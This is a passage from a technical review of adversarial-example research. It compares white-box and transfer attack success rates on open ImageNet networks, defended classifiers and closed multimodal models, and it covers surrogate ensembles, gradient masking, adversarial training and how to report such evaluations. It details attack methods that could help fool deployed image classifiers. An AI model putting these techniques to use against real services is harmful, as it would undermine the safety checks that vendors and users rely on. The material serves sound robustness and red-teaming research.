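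None of these works compares white-box and transfer attacks on the same text-answering model using the targeted success rate reported for the closed models. Jia and colleagues' transferred images succeeded on 82.1% of pairs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights anyone can download. Running a gradient attack on that model with the same 1,000 pairs, budget and judge would be straightforward and would supply the white-box baseline.

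For the closed models, the transfer rates give only upper limits on the gap. At a threshold of 0.5, these limits are 18 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 19 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A better transfer attack would lower them without any change to the models.

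## Open ImageNet models: transfer benchmarks with a white-box baseline

Anyone who downloads an open model can run white-box and transfer attacks on it with the same images, goal and budget, which gives both success rates needed to calculate the gap. But most of these models are research networks, not deployed services. The surrogate and the target have also usually learned the same thousand ImageNet classes from the same photographs, which makes transfer easier.

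### From ResNet-50 to other networks

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares dozens of transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most attacks use 1,000 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The undefended targets are three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

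The table shows four untargeted attacks. The first is the ordinary ten-step gradient attack. The second adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths out variation between steps. The third also computes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the picture. The last, OPS, combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies. Other attacks in the benchmark used the targets' own weights, and the white-box column gives the highest of their success rates.

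| Target | White-box | Ten plain steps | With momentum | With random resizing | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 100% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 100% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 100% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 27.5% | 90.6% |

Every white-box rate is 100%, so the retained share equals the transfer rate, and the gap is 100% minus that rate. For ViT, a transformer, the gap is 92.5 points with plain steps and 9.4 with OPS. For VGG-16, it falls from 63.5 points to 1.2. All four attacks succeeded on at least 98.7% of pictures on ResNet-50, the surrogate, so success rates there were of almost no use in predicting these differences.

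The rates include pictures that the target misclassified before the attack, which matters only for the weak attacks. If the plain attack corrected no errors, VGG-16 misclassified at most 36.5% of the pictures beforehand. If it misclassified that many, the plain attack caused no new errors, but OPS still succeeded on 98.1% of the pictures that VGG-16 had classified correctly.

Attacks also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. ATT, a method designed for transformers, succeeded on every picture against the ViT surrogate, on 61.1% against ResNet-50 and on 79.7% against VGG-16. The gaps are 38.9 points for ResNet-50 and 20.3 for VGG-16.

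Results for targeted attacks vary even more. Two attacks, SU and L2T, made ResNet-50 give the chosen label every time. When transferred, SU, which also attacks a random crop of the picture, succeeded on 7.0% of pictures on MobileNet-v2 and 0.9% on ViT. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, succeeded on 88.6% and 41.5%. An ensemble attack that apparently had MobileNet-v2's weights reached 99.7% on that network, so L2T's gap there is about 11 points and its retained share is 89%. In 2016, Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks with a single surrogate reached at most 4%.

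### Architecture and training data

In the table, images made on ResNet-50 transfer better to other convolutional networks than to ViT, which suggests that similar architectures share weaknesses. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, examined this more systematically. One experiment used three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, with each of the 12 networks as both surrogate and target, for a total of 144 pairs. In 12 of these pairs, the surrogate and target are the same network, so their success rates are white-box rates.

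None of the 12 networks withstood a white-box attack. Adversarial images transferred well between different sizes of the same family. Between families, a network's basic mechanism predicted transfer poorly. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which uses self-attention, the mechanism of transformers. This is possibly because many of ConvNeXt's other design choices come from transformers.

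Neither benchmark varies the training data to see how much transfer depends on it. Suya and colleagues cite work in which removing most of the overlap between the surrogate's and the target's training data significantly reduced attack success. The loss was small in the MetaMind test, where the substitute's training started from home-made digits, but photographs vary far more than digits.

### Making the surrogate's gradients more useful

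Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that two ImageNet networks' gradients for the same photograph are often almost at right angles. An attacker can retrain the surrogate to make its gradients less specific to that model. DRA, for example, fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to the directions in which pictures become more typical of a class. Model Alignment fine-tunes it to bring its predictions closer to those of a second, independently trained model.

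In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the momentum attack succeeded against ViT on 14.5% of images with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Model Alignment raised this to 38.4% and DRA to 75.3%. On VGG-16, both raised it from 57.9% to more than 95%. Neither method needs the target's gradients. The results don't directly prove that alignment with the target caused the improvement, because the benchmark doesn't measure the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients.

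Zheng and colleagues instead model the perturbations that an attack tends to produce on each network and calculate how much these differ between two networks, which they call Adversarial Divergence. Across the 144 pairs, attacks generally transferred more often when the divergence was smaller. Estimating it for a closed service would require at least query access, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

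DRA's advantage also depends on the budget. Zheng and colleagues found that DRA and three other methods did very well with large budgets, but their success rates fell more than those of other methods when the budget shrank. These four methods are designed to alter what the picture appears to show, which takes larger changes than pushing it across the nearest decision boundary.

### More surrogates

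Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone and on an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The ensemble raised success from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. With ResNet-50 alone, OPS reached 90.6% on ViT and 96.3% on Swin, so better input transformations raised success more than three extra surrogates did. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of methods. The best pair combined the two approaches, using an attack that transforms separate blocks of the picture with an ensemble of surrogates, and averaged 78.5% success across the targets.

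Each extra surrogate requires more time and memory. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), going from three surrogates to four raised average success across eight targets from 40.6% to 45.2%. An attack that used only two of the four at each step reached 44.4% and took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven other ImageNet networks. The success rate roughly followed

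$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture, and $C$ also depends on the attack's settings and the chosen label. Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The researchers report an improvement of more than 30% on image classifiers. If this means percentage points, the six doublings from 1 to 64 added at least five points each on average. At five points per doubling, another 20 points would take 1,024 surrogates. The formula must also fail eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

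In their theory, the researchers treat surrogates as a random sample from a population of models that includes the target. As the sample grows, the image that works best on the surrogates approaches the one that works best on the whole population. They acknowledge that their networks don't strictly meet this sampling assumption, because all are public models trained on ImageNet. A private model trained on different data might not belong to the same population, in which case adding more ImageNet surrogates might help less.

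When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of up to 30 networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other out and the attack stalled. They avoided this with CWA, a method that favours directions on which the surrogates agree. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which used only four surrogates, CWA did worse than plain averaging on ViT (23.9% compared with 32.2%), so its benefit may depend on having many surrogates.

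An attacker can make an ensemble more effective by using a few queries to find which surrogates to weight more heavily. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports successful targeted attacks with 20 surrogates and an average of three queries. The attack searches over one weight per surrogate, so it adjusts 20 numbers instead of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224×224 RGB image.

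### Generated images without a budget

The attacks described so far all make limited changes to an existing photograph. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) instead use an image generator and set no limit on the size of the change. They start from a picture of a particular subject, such as a backpack, and add a secondary object, called a carrier, to the background. They then use ResNet-50's gradients to steer the last 15 steps of the generator towards a chosen label.

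The researchers tested 600 combinations of subject and target label on ResNet-50 and on five networks that were not used to create the attack: ResNet-101, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. An attack counts as successful if the target label is among the classifier's top five. The table averages the results for two kinds of carrier.

| How the image is made | ResNet-50 | Five unseen networks | Difference (points) | Retained share |
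|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject pasted onto a new background, then attacked | 99.6% | 20.7% | 78.9 | 21% |
| Background repainted, then attacked | 99.2% | 27.6% | 71.6 | 28% |
| Attacked while the background is repainted | 73.3% | 30.1% | 43.2 | 41% |

The difference is based on the attack success rate on the surrogate, because the researchers didn't run white-box attacks on the five unseen networks. The third method has a smaller difference mostly because it was less successful on ResNet-50, not because its attacks transferred better.

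The averages also obscure a large difference between the carriers. One kind of carrier belongs to the target class, so an image that the attack tries to get labelled "school bus" has a school bus in the background. With these carriers, the target label was in the unseen networks' top five for 34% to 55% of images. But the label was already in the top five for about 36% of the images before the attack, and including it isn't a mistake when the object is visible.

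With a carrier from another class, the transfer rate was 3.0% to 7.2%. Without any carrier, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of images on ResNet-50 and 2.2% on the unseen networks. For the two methods that almost always work on ResNet-50, the gap is therefore probably above 90 points on images that don't contain the target object. The surrogate's gradients didn't transfer even without a perturbation budget.

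### Comparing attacks that know the same things

In their survey, Suya and colleagues classify black-box attacks by the attacker's access to the target and by the attacker's own data. For the data, they consider how closely it matches the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

The survey found no published attack for many of the resulting combinations, including those in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for example, could download ImageNet but not the hospital's scans.

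By the same criteria, some comparisons are unfair. In its developers' comparison, ODS-RGF, a query attack that takes its search directions from surrogates, needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in a simple hybrid that first tries a transfer attack and runs Square Attack only on the images where that fails.

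| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same knowledge, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. Their success rates were nearly the same, so the white-box gap would have reflected almost none of this difference in queries.

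Computing time can also distort comparisons. Researchers often give every attack the same number of iterations, although an iteration can take much longer in one method than in another. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch. On DenseNet-201, one targeted attack's success rate rose from less than 20% to nearly 80% when it ran past the usual 40 iterations. If a white-box attack always succeeded, stopping at 40 iterations would widen the gap from about 20 points to more than 80.

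An attacker who can't query the target can't easily tell when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every picture almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Running an attack for longer doesn't always help. Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks worked best after ten iterations and got worse by 50.

### How far the gaps carry over to services

The smallest gaps in these benchmarks come from conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the target's labels, has surrogates trained on the same photographs and sends images that are already the right size. Some researchers also test the images before saving them as files, which Wang and colleagues advise against. A service that resizes images and was trained on different labels could therefore have a much larger gap than the 1.2 points that OPS leaves on VGG-16.

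Attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of query attacks on open models, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of pictures with a budget of 1/255 and on all of them with 32/255. Suya and colleagues found that the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks on Inception-v3 fell below 60% when they halved the budget to 8/255. Results at 16/255 are of little use for judging a service whose users would notice changes of that size.

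Zhao and colleagues' tests on Google Cloud Vision suggest that the ranking of attacks may not carry over to deployed classifiers either. Wang and colleagues warn that newer public ResNet weights are harder to attack, so two studies of "ResNet-50" may have tested different targets.

The white-box rates are more consistent. In both benchmarks, strong attacks succeeded on practically every picture against undefended convolutional and transformer networks. If a vendor runs an ordinary undefended network, it is therefore reasonable to assume a white-box rate near 100% at 16/255 and to estimate the gap as 100% minus the measured black-box rate. That estimate could be far too high for a classifier trained to resist attacks.

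## Defended classifiers and misleading white-box results

A white-box attack succeeds on nearly every image against an ordinary network, but on fewer against one trained to resist attacks. The main method for this is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. In the version of adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues examined, the defender instead solves

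$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. The program attacks the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly, and then repeats the attack on the updated network.

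The resulting network still makes errors under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such CIFAR-10 classifier to 47% with a budget of about 8/255, whereas an undefended network would fall to about zero. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *PubDef* that accuracy on these images was 80.4% for an undefended ImageNet network and 63.0% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they found.

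### Black-box attacks on defended models

Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They first compared an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. LGV, which attacks many slightly different versions of a surrogate, succeeded on 90.1% of pictures against the undefended network and on less than 3% against the defended one. TREMBA uses surrogates to learn promising patterns and then searches among them with queries. Its success rate was 89.6% against the undefended network and 3.6% against the defended one, where four times as many search steps raised it only to 5.2%.

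They then compared the success rates of black-box attacks with those of AutoAttack on a range of defended models. The abstract reports 13 attacks and eight defences, but the tables list 14 and nine. The strongest black-box attack was usually Square Attack, a random search that is also part of AutoAttack, run here with 1,000 queries per image.

| Defended model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Gap (points) | Retained share |
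|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 30.0 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 27.8 | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 27.8 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 19.1 | 32% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 17.3 | 33% |

The gap between white-box and black-box success shrinks from 30 points on ResNet-18 to 17 on Swin-L, but the share of white-box success that the black-box attacker retains also falls, from 41% to 33%. The gap is smaller on Swin-L because white-box attacks succeed less often on it, not because hiding the weights matters less. The gap equals the white-box rate multiplied by the share of success that the black-box attacker loses. Since the white-box rate on Swin-L is 26%, the gap can't exceed 26 points even if every black-box attack fails.

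TREMBA shows the same effect more strongly. Assuming white-box attacks always succeed on the undefended ResNet-50, TREMBA's gap is about 10 points and its retained share is 90%. On the defended ResNet-50, the gap is 40 points and the share is 8%. On Swin-L, the gap is smaller, at 25 points, but the share is also lower, at 5%.

The AutoAttack column gives 43.84% for the defended ResNet-50, but the model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 34.96%, so it mislabels 65% of all pictures. The 43.84% figure fits a count restricted to pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Djilani and colleagues' formula counts any change of label, so if the black-box columns follow it literally, the retained shares are slightly off.

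A low white-box rate doesn't guarantee a low transfer rate either. The model with the lowest AutoAttack rate, 25.48%, combines a defended network with an ordinary one. BASES, an attack that uses queries to weight its surrogates, succeeded on 4.77% of images against this combination, compared with 1.26% against Swin-L alone. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network shares weaknesses with the attacker's ordinary surrogates.

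At a budget of 16/255, TREMBA's success on the defended ResNet-50 rises to 32.7%, while the other attacks that use surrogates stay below 16%. There is no AutoAttack rate for that budget, but it would probably be much higher than 44%, because the perturbations are four times as large as in the standard test. The gap may well be wider too.

### Surrogates as robust as the target

Most of these attacks used ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated them with an adversarially trained surrogate of the same architecture and added a defended Swin-B to BASES's ensemble. The table gives the results for BASES and for GHOST, which randomly varies the connections inside one surrogate.

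| Target | GHOST, ordinary surrogate | GHOST, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES with robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 49.36% | 17.95% | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| ResNet-18, defended | 1.13% | 14.15% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Swin-L, defended | 0.53% | 8.16% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Across all the attacks, robust surrogates raised success on defended targets by an average of about 6.4 points and lowered it on the undefended target by about 35. The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that defended targets' gradients align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures differ.

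LGV is an exception that supports this explanation. It first retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate, and the retrained networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while GHOST's surrogates had about 52%. LGV therefore attacked defended targets with surrogates that were no longer robust, and its success on Swin-L rose only from 1.10% to 1.57%.

With Swin-L still the target, the better surrogates cut BASES's gap from 24.7 points to 13.4 and raised its retained share from 5% to 48%. Part of the improvement may come from Swin-B, a smaller network from the same family with the same kind of defence. An attacker on a closed service may not have a surrogate so similar to the target.

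### How a gradient can mislead

In some tests a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box one. This negative gap is a sign that the white-box attack was too weak, usually because the classifier's gradients are masked and give the attack the wrong direction or none.

A classifier with a single pixel can illustrate this. Let $x$ be the change to the pixel, with a budget of 8 steps in either direction, and let the lead be the correct label's score minus the best wrong label's score. The classifier errs when the lead is negative. Suppose that

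$$\text{lead}(x) = \begin{cases} 3 & x < -1 \\ 4 + x & -1 \le x \le 1 \\ 7 - 2x & x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Every change above 3.5 causes an error, so adversarial examples fill more than a quarter of the allowed range. But the slope at the original picture is +1, so an attacker who follows it would lower the pixel.

| Attack | Final change | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step along the classifier's gradient | −8 | 3 | Fails |
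| Repeated steps of 2 along the classifier's gradient | −2 | 3 | Fails, because the slope there is zero |
| One full step along a surrogate's gradient, where the lead is $4 - x$ | +8 | −9 | Succeeds |
| A random start at +2, then a step of 6 along the classifier's gradient | +8 | −9 | Succeeds |

The first two white-box attacks succeed 0% of the time and the transfer attack succeeds 100% of the time, so the measured gap is minus 100 points. The random start shows that the classifier's own gradient is useful just outside the small bump around the original picture.

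A stepped function has the same effect. Suppose a defence rounds $x$ to the nearest multiple of 5 before a network whose lead is $4 - x$. Small changes to the original picture then have no effect, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack leaves the picture unchanged. But a change of 8 rounds to 10 and gives a lead of −6. Athalye and colleagues solve this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the output but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient becomes −1, and the attack raises $x$ to 8.

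### The defences of 2017 and 2018

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found negative gaps on two large ImageNet networks. Both networks had been trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, which takes much less computation than an iterative attack. The researchers attacked these networks and undefended versions of them with a single step at a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images, including any errors made before the attack.

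| Target | Own gradient | Best transferred images | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 43.8% | 25.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 38.0% | 12.7 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 36.3% | −9.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 31.0% | −9.6 |

Single-step adversarial training can reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that a single step barely raises the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found the second. On the defended Inception v3, the average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the undefended version. The defended network's gradient was larger, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but it no longer indicated where the loss was high. Adversarial images made with this gradient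 were also weak against other networks.

Transferred single-step images fooled the defended Inception v3, although its developers had concluded that it would resist black-box attackers. They already knew that multi-step attacks with full access defeated the network, but they drew this conclusion because those attacks transferred poorly.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the model on adversarial examples made on other networks. Because those networks are fixed, the model can't weaken the examples by distorting its own gradients. Their best model won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had only black-box access. The method is not a general solution, however. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also introduced an attack that takes a small random step before the gradient step, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*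 (2019) notes that this attack still fools ensemble-trained models.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to resist white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used steps without a useful gradient, some made random choices, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For random defences, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. For the long chains, they rewrote the problem using variables that avoid the chain. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

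They list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The one-pixel classifier shows the second and fourth signs. Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves given a similar warning. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence that the white-box baseline is right, because a masked classifier may also resist the chosen black-box attack.

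### AutoAttack and newer ensembles

AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks and counting the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is extremely confident. The other avoids this by using a ratio, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. If a defence multiplies all scores by 100, the top label's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to 0, but the ratio is still 0.5.

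The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, so masking the gradients doesn't disable it. Croce and Hein's best gradient attack trailed Square Attack by 15 points on one CIFAR-10 classifier, and combining the four attacks corrected the baseline for that classifier.

Researchers also compare black-box and white-box attacks to check new defences. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that black-box attacks on its defences were weaker than white-box attacks, and that AutoAttack left about the same accuracy as a strong gradient attack alone. Square Attack, the black-box component of AutoAttack, therefore found few errors that the gradient attack had missed. This is reassuring only to the extent that a random search with limited queries would have found such errors.

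In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) address two other weaknesses of AutoAttack. It tests only one budget at a time, and it doesn't show how much a better attack could achieve. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change to each picture, so one run gives a success rate for every budget. For example, if an attack finds changes of 2/255, 5/255 and 9/255 on three pictures, it succeeds on one of them at a budget of 4/255 and on two at 8/255.

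The researchers chose combinations of such attacks using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. They limited each combination to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture. With the largest limit and the standard L2 budgets, their ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, accuracy fell to 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack, so an evaluator who used AutoAttack as the baseline would have understated the white-box success rate over all pictures by 4.8 points. Under L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

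Testing many budgets also changes which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. But their ensembles contain only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that these won't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients. An evaluator who suspects masking still needs Square Attack or another black-box attack. Their framework could include one, since it only needs the smallest perturbation each attack found.

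### Which test matters for a closed service?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box tests give the attacker unrealistic powers. They propose a narrower threat model in which the attacker can use any public model as a surrogate but can't train one or send the target long series of queries. They expect the vendor to stop query attacks by other means, such as rate limits and monitoring.

Their defence, PubDef, trains a network on adversarial examples made on other models, much like ensemble adversarial training. For ImageNet, the examples came from only three public models, chosen because they had been trained in different ways. The researchers tested PubDef against adversarial examples made with 11 attack methods on 24 public models, and report accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The table also gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Square Attack with 1,000 queries.

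| Training | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transfer attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transfer attack | CIFAR-10, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Best adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |

PubDef does much better against transfer attacks from public models and loses little accuracy on ordinary pictures. With full access to the model, however, projected gradient descent reduces its accuracy to 0%. The transfer attack succeeded on about 20% of the ImageNet pictures that PubDef had labelled correctly, so the gap is about 80 points, and the defence is designed to make it large.

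Its lead over adversarial training may be smaller than the table suggests. The fall from 63.0% to 36.2% means the attack succeeded on about 43% of the pictures the adversarially trained model had got right. AutoAttack, a white-box attack, had almost exactly the same success rate on the same developers' ResNet-50 in Djilani and colleagues' tests. Ordinary transfer attacks rarely come so close to a white-box attack. A likely explanation is that the 24 surrogates included the baseline, which is a public model, or a near copy of it. If so, a private model that a vendor adversarially trained would keep more than 36.2% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy would be about 54% if attacks using robust surrogates succeeded on about 14% of pictures, as they did on Djilani and colleagues' defended ResNet-18.

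The main objection to PubDef is that it suits only models whose weights stay secret. Sitawarin and colleagues concede this, and also that attackers can reverse-engineer a model shipped to users, as happened with phone apps. A well-funded attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's answers as labels, as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind. None of the 264 attacks tests this kind of attack. Djilani and colleagues give a further reason to run white-box tests. They found that defences designed to withstand AutoAttack also resisted most black-box attacks, so a vendor can get both kinds of protection from one defence.

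The best reply is that adversarial training makes the service worse for every customer to guard against an attacker who may never appear. Tramèr and colleagues likewise call black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models. To counter query-based attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues combined PubDef with an existing defence that adds random noise to each input. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries from the Square attack rose from 8.8% to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of an adversarially trained model with the same noise. The noise lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%, still about 4 points above the adversarially trained model's. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to average out the noise.

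The choice depends largely on how likely the weights are to leak. After a leak, PubDef's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures would be 0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50's would be about 35%. Based on the published transfer results, PubDef's expected accuracy on attacked pictures is higher if the chance of a leak is below about 43%. That threshold drops to about 21% if an adversarially trained model would really reach 54% accuracy on attacked pictures while its weights are private. On unattacked pictures, PubDef is 15.6 points more accurate whether or not the weights leak.

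## How to report a black-box result against a white-box baseline

If a black-box attack fools a classifier on 59% of pictures, hiding the weights may be protecting the classifier considerably or hardly at all, depending on how often a white-box attack succeeds on the same pictures and how many of them the classifier would mislabel anyway. An evaluator therefore has to test both attacks under the same conditions and run controls to measure the errors that neither attack caused.

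### Conditions to fix before the test

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by its goals, capabilities and knowledge. To measure the gap, the evaluator gives both attackers the same goal and capabilities, such as the size of the change they may make, and lets only their knowledge differ. Otherwise the gap also includes the effect of differences in goal or capabilities. For example, in Zhou and colleagues' headline result for phone apps, the access changed and so did the budget, by a factor of 100.

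The report should state what the attacker sees and how many queries the attacker may send, because the description "black-box, 10,000 queries" can cover very different success rates. Suya and colleagues note that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost every time.

Prior knowledge needs its own entry, because researchers use "black-box" in different senses. In the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knows the architecture, or has data distributed like the training data, is "gray-box". By that definition, many transfer tests on open ImageNet models are gray-box, although the researchers call them black-box. Listing what the attacker has is safer. For each surrogate, the list should include the architecture, the exact weights,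 the training data and the overlap with the target's images and labels. Suya and colleagues grade the overlap as none, partial or complete. For a commercial service, the entry will often be "unknown".

The evaluator should choose the surrogate and the attack's settings, including when to stop, without looking at the target's outputs. An evaluator who tries many settings on the target and reports only the best result has in effect given the attacker extra queries.

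To define the attack's goal, evaluators should state whether any wrong label counts as a success, how they picked the target labels, and which answers count as correct. They should give the budget with its norm, pixel scale and image size, since an L2 budget of 1.0 allows a change 255 times larger on a scale from 0 to 1 than on a scale from 0 to 255.

The evaluator must also say where in the image pipeline the attack alters the image, because encoding and resizing can weaken the attack. According to Wu and colleagues, the prediction function in PyTorch accepts decimals and even negative pixel values without an error, so an attack can easily end up using pictures that no image file could hold. Both attacks should start from the same point, preferably the file that a customer would upload.

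Finally, a result for a hosted service needs the test dates and model version. One attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o but 23% of the time on GPT-5.4, so naming only "ChatGPT" as the target would be too vague. If the vendor doesn't publish version numbers, the evaluator can send the same unaltered pictures at the start and end of the test. A change in the answers suggests that the vendor updated the model or that the model's answers vary between requests.

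### Clean error and random noise

The clean error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. To measure it, the evaluator runs the unaltered pictures through the same pipeline and scoring rule as the attacked ones. Only pictures that the classifier gets right at this stage count in the denominator of the attack success rate.

For the noise control, the evaluator randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by the full L-infinity budget, or scales random noise to the full L2 budget. Each picture gets one noise pattern, with no surrogate filter. Mao and colleagues used such a filter in their tests on cloud platforms, where noise caused more errors than the average gradient attack.

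The success rate of random noise depends on how many patterns are tried per picture. Suppose that one random pattern in 200 fools the classifier on a certain picture. A single pattern will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who tries 1,000 independent patterns has a 99% chance of finding one that works. Testing a single pattern measures the effect of the noise itself. A query attack with 1,000 queries also needs to be compared with random noise that gets 1,000 attempts, to show whether the attack's search method beats blind guessing.

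Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns per picture to test the white-box attack. If the noise fools the classifier on pictures where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack needs improvement.

Simple image edits are also worth testing, because a test that includes only gradient and query attacks would miss attacks that use them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, not by optimisation.

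### A strong baseline, or a named stand-in

The white-box baseline should come from attacks tailored to the particular model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences, each published with its own robustness tests. For most of them, the researchers wrote a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after seeing where the attack failed. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacks got past all thirteen defences. A standard attack with default settings might have made some of them look sound.

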